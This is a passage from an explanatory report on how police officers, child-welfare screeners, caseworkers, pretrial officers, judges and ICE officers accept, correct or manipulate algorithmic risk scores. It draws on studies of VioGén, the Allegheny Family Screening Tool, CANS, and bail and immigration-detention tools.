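| Fear of blame for departing from the score | Officers raise more scores when managers promise to support them |
| Scarce protection | Officers privately rate the danger higher but leave the level unchanged where patrols are short |
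| Automation bias | Given a file with clear evidence of danger, officers who see a low score first rate it lower than officers who do not |

The causes can overlap, since a busy officer may be more prone to automation bias. Ujué Agudo, who worked on the experiment with simulated defendants, told the New York Times that people should state their decision before they see the computer's. VioGén could take this easy first step by recording an officer's own rating when the form is complete and showing the score afterwards.

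Researchers would also need to know what happened to the women, and police records show only part of this. In a ministry sample of 32,466 cases, 9% of foreign-born women reported another attack within a year, compared with 18% of women born in Spain. But from 2015 to 2021, relative to their numbers in the population, foreign-born women were about five times as likely to be killed after reporting a partner. Martínez Garay suggests that foreign-born women may report new attacks less often, for instance because they fear deportation. If so, low scores for these women would look more accurate than they are, and an officer who raised one could appear to have made a mistake.

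The official studies that Martínez Garay reviews test how well the forms predict new attacks, not whether officers improve on those predictions. Her team could not independently check even the predictions, because the first sample the ministry sent had no data on repeat attacks and the second had only a rough substitute.

Catalonia has been more open with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Its government publishes anonymised data for outside researchers to analyse, and in 2024 it published an audit it had commissioned. RisCanvi also overestimates risk in many cases, but a prisoner whose risk is overestimated may lose a chance of parole. Reviewers therefore have as much reason to look for scores that are too high as for scores that are too low, so the same acceptance rate would mean something different in a Catalan prison than in a Spanish police station.

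### The 2025 reform

The government announced a revised system, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), officials described it as a long-planned update. Police must now enter more information about each woman, and agencies can share information more easily.

The reform also abolished the "not appreciated" risk level, so every woman is now rated low risk or above. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad acknowledges in the protocol that some women rated "not appreciated" later suffered serious attacks. The practical change for women at that level may be small, because police already had to reassess them within 90 days, and the same limit now applies to low-risk women without court-ordered protection. The old limit for low-risk women was 60 days, so some women may now wait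 longer.

Sanz Gallardo believes that VioGén 2 gives officers more room for judgment. They will have more information, but their formal power is the same. The protocol describes the final decision as the officer's, whether or not the officer agrees with the algorithm, yet officers can still only raise the score. They may add observations but don't have to. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* had recommended that officers provide a written justification with the score. Such a rule would make accepting a score take some effort too, though an officer could satisfy it with a stock phrase.

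The Star's report on the reform used the old 95% figure. A new rate would not be directly comparable, because officers no longer need to override the algorithm to move a woman from negligible to low risk. The number of overrides could therefore fall even if officers reviewed scores as before. A fair comparison would count only the cases that officers raised to medium or above, before and after June 2025, and would allow for any change in the scores.

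## Child-welfare workers who correct, copy or work around risk scores

Spanish police may have good reasons for keeping most of VioGén's scores, but researchers cannot say how many the police should have changed without knowing which scores were wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused wrong risk scores to be shown to the workers who answer the county's child-welfare hotline. Researchers later obtained both the scores shown and the scores the workers should have seen, so they could tell which scores were wrong.

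### From the call to the decision

A caller, such as a teacher, tells a screener about a child who may be in danger. The county must investigate allegations of abuse, but the screener has discretion over reports of neglect and similar concerns. The screener can look up everyone named in the report in the county's records. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that a call takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, from collecting the information to finishing the report.

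The screener also judges how serious the case is. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes an early study in which screeners rated both the risk and the threat to the child's safety from 1 to 3 in each case. The researchers multiplied the two ratings to get the screener's own score.

The screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool only after entering the details of the case. Unlike VioGén, the tool is a statistical model trained on past cases. It uses hundreds of facts from county records, including earlier reports, criminal justice records and use of public welfare, to produce a family risk score from 1 to 20. In the first version, introduced in August 2016, the screener saw the highest score for any child in the report. That version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the child would be removed from home. Later versions predict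 only removal.

If a child's score for removal risk was 18 or more, the first version of the tool flagged the report for "mandatory" investigation. The screener could still recommend against investigating, but a supervisor had to approve that recommendation. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of these flags in the early study. The investigators who visit families never see the score, so their findings are a partly independent check on the screener's decision.

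### What workers did with wrong scores

When the tool looked up a family's history, some database queries returned zero instead of the true value, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. The fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, and the screeners did not know about it.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, an accident that creates groups for researchers to compare. They examined 11,802 reports received by December 2017 in which the screener saw a score and had a choice. For each report, they compared the displayed score with the score the model gave from the correct data.

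The workers did not simply follow the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of reports for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The investigators' decisions suggest that this was sensible, since they opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations where the correct score was higher, compared with 15% of the rest.

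Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those that should not have been flagged, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report. But below the top of the scale, they treated reports with inflated scores much like reports with correct ones.

They could do this because they had information that the fault had not affected. Screeners had heard the caller's account and could still open the correct records. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. The screen showed only a score, without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that showing those facts might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers to trust the false zeros and look no further.

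Workers may not have recognised the errors, however. A screener who ignored the score entirely would also have investigated more of the families whose true risk was higher, because their records looked worse. But workers did not ignore the score entirely. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%.

The same researchers analysed a different selection of the reports in a longer paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). According to its appendix, the displayed score was too low in 53% of 10,946 reports after the launch, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most errors were small, and some arose because information about a family changed later. But about 69% of the reports that should have had a flag did not have one, and workers investigated these at about the same rate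 as reports that had one.

The longer paper also found a limit to the natural experiment. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score was too low. Workers who ignored the display would have treated the two groups alike, so the families with understated scores must have differed in some other way. The fault probably distorted scores most for families with long records, since a false zero changes nothing for a family with no history. The errors were therefore not random, and some of the workers' apparent skill at correcting scores may reflect how alarming those particular cases were.

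Weaker evidence pointed the other way, toward automation bias. Workers investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than comparable reports without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. But only 41 reports were wrongly flagged, and neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. The result is compatible with the 57% in the first paper, because workers could resist a false flag more than a correct one and still be influenced by it. They may also have investigated to avoid the extra work of asking a supervisor for approval, rather than because they trusted the computer too much.

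Earlier training may not explain the corrections. Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners who had worked before the launch with those hired afterwards. The newer workers' decisions followed the score more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that these workers were worse at compensating for wrong scores. Both groups could consult the same records, which may have mattered more than experience.

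Screeners corrected individual cases, but this did not lead anyone to repair the tool quickly. A screener who sees a low score for an alarming family can investigate and move on to the next call, and may assume that the model weighs things differently. Someone has to compare many disagreements between screeners and the tool to see the pattern. The county did disclose the fault and share the data, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call uncommon.

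The workers' decisions also produced a smaller racial gap than the scores alone would have. They investigated 62% of reports involving a Black child and 53% of others. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the tool had chosen the same number of reports by score, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. They also found that the gap had been about the same before the tool arrived. The county's summary cites another study, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, in which the tool narrowed the gap among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. That study used reports unaffected by the tool as its comparison, so the two studies measure slightly different things.

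### Copying the score before or after it appears

A screener's own rating is useful to a reviewer only if the screener reached it independently of the computer's risk score. Suppose a screener rates a case as low risk, then runs the tool and sees a high score of 19. The screener may want to raise the rating, either because they think they missed a danger or because they worry that disagreeing with the tool will look bad later. After a few such cases, the screener may start to guess the score in advance and rate to match it.

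Allegheny County has some of the pressures that encourage anticipation. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed call screeners there. According to a summary by the county's Department of Human Services, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They did not know which facts the model used or how it weighed them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out.

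Workers may rerun the tool out of curiosity, but doing so also teaches them how to steer the score. The tool takes most of its data from records that screeners cannot change, but it scores a family from the records of the people listed on the report, and screeners decide which other household members to add. A worker who has learned that adding a certain relative raises the score could include or leave out that person in a doubtful case. The interviews show workers experimenting with the tool, but they do not show workers using what they learned to change an outcome.

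The early study found that screeners' decisions matched their own ratings more closely than they matched the score. This suggests the ratings were not just copies of the score, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a screener who has already decided to investigate may choose a rating to fit that decision.

Invented numbers can show what is lost when a screener copies the model. Suppose 100 children are in serious danger, the model gives 20 of them low scores, and a screener working alone would also miss 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only about 4 children, so the screener can catch 16 of the 20 that the model missed. If the screener copies the model, the review catches none of the 20. Real screeners and models use many of the same records, so their mistakes will overlap more than chance would suggest, but a screener who also listens to the caller should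 still catch some of the children the model missed.

Copying the score also hides the fact that review has stopped working, because a manager who sees the worker's rating match the score in case after case may take it as confirmation that both are right. A worker can have good reason to change a rating after seeing a high score, which may prompt them to reread the records and find something important. But if the new rating replaces the old one, nobody can tell whether the worker reconsidered the case or copied the score.

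### Raising a child's score to raise the foster parents' pay

Workers at another agency did change the information they entered into the computer. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) examines a state-contracted agency in the Midwestern United States that served about 900 families. From August 2019 to March 2020, a researcher observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff, including case managers, supervisors and a therapist.

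State rules required caseworkers to use a scored assessment called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). A caseworker rates a foster child's mental-health needs and behaviour over the past 30 days, and a fixed procedure turns the ratings into recommendations and a sum of money. This makes CANS closer to the points table for Mara's rent claim than to Allegheny's statistical model. Caseworkers complete it when a child enters care or moves to a new home, and again every six months.

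The assessment began as a way to describe what a child needed. The state later also used it to decide how much to pay foster parents, reasoning that a child with greater needs costs more to look after.

| What depended on the ratings | What happened if a caseworker rated the child's needs too high |
|---|---|
| Payment to the foster parents | They received more money |
| Services for the child | The child could be sent to therapy without needing it |
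| Recommended type of foster home | The tool could recommend a more specialised home, though few were available |
| Record of the child's progress | The child could appear to be doing badly, which could affect later decisions about where to live |

When foster parents thought the payment was too low, caseworkers raised the ratings of the child's needs until the tool produced a higher sum. Foster parents also exaggerated difficult behaviour. A proper assessment required interviews with teachers and relatives too, but caseworkers with many cases often spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the result. Of the 20 people interviewed, 18 recognised that caseworkers manipulated the tool. New staff learned how to do this from colleagues.

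The payment rule gave caseworkers a reason to work around the scores, because when good foster parents helped a child recover, the child's assessed needs fell at the next assessment and so did the payment. Interviewees already considered the basic rate too low, and some foster parents had given notice because they could not afford to continue. Another move can harm a child who has already lost one home, so caseworkers prioritized keeping the child in the placement.

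Saxena and colleagues attribute the manipulation mainly to a lack of autonomy. The tool left caseworkers no room to use their judgment about its result, so they regained control by changing the inputs. They could lawfully have requested an "exceptional" payment instead, which covered costs such as transport or therapy and needed a supervisor's approval. One supervisor said that caseworkers rarely thought of this because they were too busy and the assessment was usually due the next day. Lack of time may therefore explain the manipulation as much as lack of autonomy does.

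Two other tools at the agency help to separate these explanations. One required caseworkers to refer a child to a specialist team if the child showed enough warning signs of sex trafficking. Caseworkers disliked having so little say, but they described making referrals they thought were wrong, not altering their answers. No payment depended on that tool. The other guided a team discussion of a child's trauma and relationships, and most interviewees valued it. The agency's leaders had refused to combine its results into a single score because they expected staff to manipulate it. These comparisons come from one agency, but they suggest that workers adjust their answers when they have a strong reason to want a particular result and no quick way to ask for it openly.

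The study reports how many people recognised the practice, but not how often caseworkers changed a rating or how much money was involved.

### When is this care, and when is it misuse?

Eight of the 20 interviewees saw the manipulation as how the system worked and did not consider it unethical or unsound. Another supervisor disagreed, saying, "Children are being exploited for payment."

In some cases, caseworkers do seem to be acting out of care for the child. One foster child had a severe mental-health crisis every year around the holidays and needed supervision day and night, so a foster parent had to leave a job. The child was well in other months, when an assessment of the past 30 days would have missed the problem. A caseworker who chose the higher rating for this child when in doubt would be using relevant knowledge that the form had no place for, much as Mara's reviewer uses the employer's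 letter.

Inventing a child's behaviour is different, even when a caseworker does it to save a good placement. The child may benefit from staying, but the false answers remain in the file. Twelve interviewees recognised that inflated scores led to services children did not need. One case manager described a therapist asking a child about sadness the child did not feel. Saxena and colleagues add that repeatedly telling foster children something is wrong with them can harm them.

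Payments can also be unfair even when caseworkers mean well. If caseworkers raise the score when foster parents complain, the money goes to parents who complain, whose children may not have the greatest needs. Some caseworkers wanted to finish the form and avoid an argument, which helps the worker but harms the child.

One practical test is whether the official would be willing to write down the true reason for the change. The caseworker with the holiday example could do so and ask for an exceptional payment, but a caseworker who reports invented symptoms could not. Nor could an official who alters answers in return for votes, as happened with Colombia's poverty score, and that official would not have the excuse of helping a child. But a worker who has no time to ask openly may hide the reason for an honest purpose, and the agency that sets the workload shares responsibility for that.

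### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny fault showed that workers could resist wrong scores, but it did not show whether giving workers scores made children better off. Grimon and Mills test this directly in the child-protection trial described earlier (February 2026 version). The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports to one Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned households, so a family reported again stayed in the same group.

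The Colorado tool was related to Allegheny's, and its scores represented a child's chance of being removed from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14% and 20 meant 48%. When comparing a child who was later removed with one who was not, the model would rank the removed child higher about 76% of the time.

The meetings gave workers a reason to think before following the score. Someone read the whole allegation aloud before a team member looked up the score, and the team then talked until everyone agreed. No score required an investigation. In training, workers had seen examples of why they should not rely on the tool alone. A first report of sexual abuse would require an investigation whatever the score. A family with a long history might score highly even if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

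Besides the fall in injury admissions, Grimon and Mills found an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect. That is about a ninth of the difference between children removed from home during the trial and those who were not. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, but the researchers had not preregistered that comparison.

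The teams achieved this without investigating more families. They investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Their meeting notes suggest that, with the history already summarised in a score, they paid more attention to what had changed in the family and what the new allegation meant. The gains were largest in complicated cases. If this explanation is right, the score helped because it freed the teams to consider information the model lacked, rather than because they copied it.

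Hospital records are a better test than the agency's own decisions, because they can show a later injury even if a worker wrongly dismissed the report. But they are an indirect measure, since many injuries are accidents and much neglect never leads to a hospital visit.

The trial also could not directly test whether the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimated the result instead, and conclude that workers with the score probably did better than both automatic decisions and a rule forcing them to investigate high scorers. This is less certain than the fall in admissions, which comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

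### The Allegheny tool today

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still describes the tool as in use on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Critics object to the tool's design and secrecy. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, found that the county could have built it in ways that might have discriminated less without a meaningful change in accuracy. The Pulitzer Center reported that families and their lawyers are not allowed to see the scores. A family therefore cannot point out that its score is based on a wrong record, and the county depends on its own staff to notice the error.

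The county has also changed what those staff see. By April 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, households that scored 18 to 20 and had a child under 16 received a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the system selected an investigation by default. Households that scored 12 or below and had only children aged 7 or older received a "low-risk" label and a default of no investigation. Supervisors regularly override these defaults.

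The low-risk default may limit how far the results of the natural experiment still apply. In 2016 and 2017, screeners who saw a score that was too low could send the family for investigation without overriding anything. If the same fault occurred under the 2024 rules, some of those families would arrive labelled low risk with a decision already filled in, and someone would have to persuade a supervisor to change it. Workers were good at catching cases with understated scores when doing so took no extra effort, but there has not yet been a similar fault to show whether they still are.

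## Bail decisions in the United States: are overrides better than the score?

Because of the software fault in Allegheny County, researchers could see how workers treated wrong scores. In American bail courts, researchers can compare outcomes instead. They count how many people missed court or were arrested again after a judge released them, then estimate how many would have done so if an algorithm had chosen whom to release. The second number is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a person held in jail would have done if released.

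After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins or drug treatment, require a payment (cash bail), or order detention. In many places the judge first sees a pretrial risk assessment, which estimates the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

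### Who produces the recommendation

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, found that most of these tools rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The widely used Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points score based on the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning PSA scores into a recommendation. Officials can change such rules, as the US agency that detains immigrants did.

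The judge makes the final decision, but a pretrial officer often handles the case first. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, including pretrial officers, their supervisors and public defenders, and visited eight jurisdictions. Most interviewees worked in Virginia, where an officer interviews the defendant in jail and fills in a points-based risk form. A state table then converts the defendant's risk level and type of charge into a recommendation for release or detention.

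Some answers on the form depend on who fills it in. At one agency, an officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, however they were paid. A colleague required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state manual lists past drug treatment as a possible sign of drug abuse but doesn't say how far back to look.

Sometimes a defendant has no score because the interview never took place. Officers suspected that jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. A judge may then take the missing score as a sign that the defendant refused to cooperate.

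### Changes made before the judge sees the file

Pretrial officers in Virginia can change what the judge receives in several ways.

| What the officer does | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Formally overrides the recommendation | The officer's different recommendation and a written reason |
| Adds a note about aggravating or mitigating circumstances | The note, with no formal override |
| Changes an answer on the form | The final answer and the recommendation it produces |

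Riley calls all of these overrides, but changing an answer is input manipulation. One officer described changing the employment or drug answers for defendants close to the threshold to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answer if it seemed legitimate.

Riley classifies these practices by whether rules or conventions govern them (formality), whether they leave a record (traceability), who can see them (observability) and whether they break an explicit rule (enforceability). Under state guidelines, officers should formally override no more than 15% of recommendations. Officers can get around this limit by writing a note instead, so a stricter limit might only lead them to rely more on notes and answers, which are harder to count.

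Officers gave several reasons for overriding the algorithm. One recommended detention for homeless heroin users because she feared they would die if released, which the tool does not predict. Another wanted extra conditions for a first-time defendant charged with arson because there was no history to assess. Others worried about public reaction or blame. One officer opposed release in rape cases whatever the tool recommended, and said, "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me."

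That officer expects the judge to correct a recommendation that is too cautious, but the judge may treat it as professional advice. The public cannot easily check either of them. A bail hearing takes place in court, but the officer makes choices during a jail interview and in an office. In Virginia, judges and prosecutors can read the resulting report before the hearing.

Kentucky removes some of this discretion by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres, without interviewing defendants. But its officers write reports on defendants' finances, drug use and past conduct, which can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Riley's interviews show how officers exert influence, but not how often they do so or whether their changes make the recommendations more accurate.

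### How to compare a judge with the algorithm

The most detailed test of judges' overrides comes from a large mid-Atlantic city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm was a points table that gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases.

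Pretrial officers in this city could also recommend an override, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations.

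A hypothetical example shows why these overrides are hard to evaluate. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 14 commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of them are the same people, and 9 of those 70 commit misconduct. The judge jailed the other 10, so we can't observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm's total could therefore be anywhere from 9, which is better than the judge's 14, to 19, which is worse.

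Researchers cannot assume that the ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. The judge may have detained them because of something in the file that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

Differences between judges help to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. In this city, a rota assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. If a lenient judge released nearly everyone with a low score, those defendants' outcomes show roughly how a strict judge's low-scoring detainees would have behaved. Where no judge released everyone, Angelova and colleagues plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different score thresholds.

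They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Both rates are shares of the defendants released. A positive difference means that the judge chose less accurately than the algorithm. Holding the release rate fixed makes the difference a measure of how well a judge picks out risky defendants, not how strict the judge is. A judge who overrode the algorithm only to detain more people, and still detained the highest scorers first, would have a difference of zero.

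### Most judges did worse

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the latest version of the study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

They also conclude that most judges (69% in the 2023 version) made overrides that were no better than random. Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Choosing people at random would also give about 14.7%, whatever the release rate. This finding is less certain than the first, because the 69% has a margin of error of about 28 points, compared with about 12 points for the 90%.

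The result depends on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because of the missing outcomes. The result depends much less on how the researchers extended the lines. When they extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

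The city's points table was also not an especially strong benchmark. A machine-learning model using the same facts lowered the misconduct rate by only another 0.4 percentage points, and 95% of the judges did worse than that model.

### What distinguished the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others in cases with similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The researchers found no significant link between judges' performance and their experience, sex, race, political party or having a law degree. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

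Inquest describes a study of nearly 70,000 New York City arraignments in which judges who had worked as prosecutors or police officers were about 4% more likely to order detention. That difference measures harshness, not accuracy. In the mid-Atlantic city, former prosecutors were no less accurate than other judges.

The main difference between the better and weaker judges seems to be how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were also more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed an aggravating factor, though both predicted misconduct.

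The weaker judges also reacted more to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. At its lowest, the weaker judges' rate was about 12 points below its earlier level, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race, while the better ones said they gave more to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

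These contrasts need some caution. The estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so the researchers put every judge with less than a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm in the better group. That group must include some judges who were probably slightly worse than the algorithm. Judges in the better group also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. Treatment may prevent misconduct, so some of the better judges' success may have come from helping defendants rather than predicting their behaviour. Cash bail also makes release depend partly on whether defendants can pay, so a risky defendant may go home while a safer one stays in jail for lack of money.

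The judges whose overrides improved on the score are still evidence that human review can do better than an algorithm, as are the tax inspectors in Senegal. Abolishing overrides would prevent other judges' mistakes, but it would also prevent these judges' corrections. An agency could instead look for the better judges by their results, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

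### A trial in which the algorithm was worse

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The results favoured the judge over the score. The judge saw the recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of cases. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes.

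The researchers also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have been arrested again. Whether that makes the PSA worse overall than the judge depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest, the judge was clearly preferable. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better.

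The results from Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city can both be true because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations as they stood, and these were generally harsher than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend bail for too many of them if officials set its threshold too low.

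In a similar trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, Imai and colleagues found that judges were harsher than the PSA. Their figures imply that, among defendants the PSA would have released, judges imposed cash bail on about 80% when they could not see its recommendation and about 72% when they could. The judges may have had some reason to disagree. Among defendants whose release recommendation the judge had not seen, 14.0% of those given cash bail were later rearrested, compared with 9.8% of those released without it. But bail itself may have changed how defendants behaved, so the comparison cannot show that the judges were right.

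### Do other aims rescue the overrides?

Judges may have aims other than minimising misconduct. They might release a defendant who has children at home, or detain one whose drug habit makes release dangerous only to the defendant. A comparison based only on misconduct could count some of these deliberate choices as errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem.

The reply that judges have other goals is weakest in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also allowed for judges who care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. To allow for judges who favour certain groups, they compared decisions within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of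 charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse within every group. The less accurate judges did not seem to be sacrificing accuracy for racial equality either. About a third of all judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to be among them.

These tests cannot rule out that judges have aims that vary from case to case, such as sparing a particular parent a month in jail. But at a fixed release rate, a judge who releases a riskier parent must detain a lower-risk defendant instead. The judge may think this trade is worthwhile, though the law in this city does not allow it.

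Researchers reach a more modest conclusion about judges' mistakes when they assume less about judges' aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Rambachan on New York City bail cases that allowed for a wider range of preferences and still found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That figure is a minimum and comes from another city, so it does not contradict the 90%, but it suggests how much the 90% depends on the assumption that judges follow the law's single aim.

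Shared aims should also lead judges to similar decisions. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched similar cases among more than 22,000 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Some of the matched cases differed in ways the data did not record. When the researchers read a sample of the rulings they could not predict, every one involved a data error, a charge elsewhere or a detail missing from the database. But these problems should affect both comparisons about equally, so they do not explain why magistrates agreed with themselves much more than with each other. If the magistrates were pursuing other aims, those aims seem to have differed from one magistrate to another.

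A better version of the reply is that judges might foresee how bail itself would change a defendant's behavior. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would make any difference. Suppose two defendants have the same high score, but cash bail would prevent one from offending and make the other more likely to offend. A judge who could tell them apart would be right to treat them differently. The better judges' use of treatment and supervision fits this idea, but no direct evidence shows that judges can reliably make this distinction.

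The score omits some of judges' aims, including protecting themselves. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, possibly because judges expected less blame if something went wrong. Elections may push judges towards detention for a similar reason. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual decisions soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

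## Immigration detention in the United States: an agency that changed the recommendation

Unlike bail judges, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) work for the agency that controls the algorithm they use. In June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the recommendations the algorithm could make. The officers kept following its recommendations, and the share of people they released fell by about half.

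ICE arrests people whom the government wants to deport and decides within 48 hours whether to detain each of them while the case continues. The law requires detention for some, such as people with certain convictions or a final deportation order. ICE can choose to detain the others, release them on conditions, or release them on bond, a payment of at least $1,500. Detainees can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but may wait weeks or months for a hearing.

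### How the tool works

ICE introduced the algorithm, called the Risk Classification Assessment, nationally in January 2013. It is a points table, not a machine-learning model. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe its four sections. In the first, an officer records whether the person is especially vulnerable, for example because of pregnancy or serious illness. The second checks government databases for legal grounds that make detention mandatory. The third scores danger to the public from the person's criminal record. The fourth scores flight risk, the chance that the person will disappear, originally from factors such as family ties, a stable address and years in the country.

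The tool converts each of the two scores into a low, medium or high risk level, then combines the levels into a recommendation.

| Original recommendation | What ICE later changed |
|---|---|
| Release under supervision in the community | Removed in June 2017 |
| Detain, but allow release on bond | Removed in February 2015 |
| Let a supervisor decide | Made about two-thirds less common in June 2017 |
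| Detain without bond | Made in more than nine out of ten cases after June 2017 |

The officer agrees or disagrees with each recommendation, giving reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor then makes the final decision.

### Officers disagreed, and the agency changed the scores

ICE had been editing the tool for years before 2017. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when the agency used 19 versions of the tool. According to them, the Obama administration expected officers to favour detention and designed the tool to nudge them away from it. Officers resisted, and disagreed more often with low risk ratings than with high ones.

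Officers' rate of disagreement with the tool also changed around presidential elections. In the year after the 2012 election, their rate of disagreement with one version fell from 30% to just over 15%. As the 2016 election approached, it rose from about 4% to almost 14%. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump in that election.

Koulish and Calvo argue that officials edited the tool to reduce this disagreement. The scoring rules, which Evans and Koulish obtained by suing the government for its records, support this claim. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that ICE changed the points for some offences and the thresholds between risk levels, so that characteristics once rated as a low danger were later rated as a medium one. When ICE introduced the tool, it also told supervisors that they could override it to follow existing local policy.

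The edits cannot explain all the fall in disagreement, because the rate halved after the 2012 election while the software stayed the same. Officers may have got used to the tool, or the mix of cases may have changed. Not every edit was a response to officers. The February 2015 version followed new enforcement priorities that the administration announced three months earlier.

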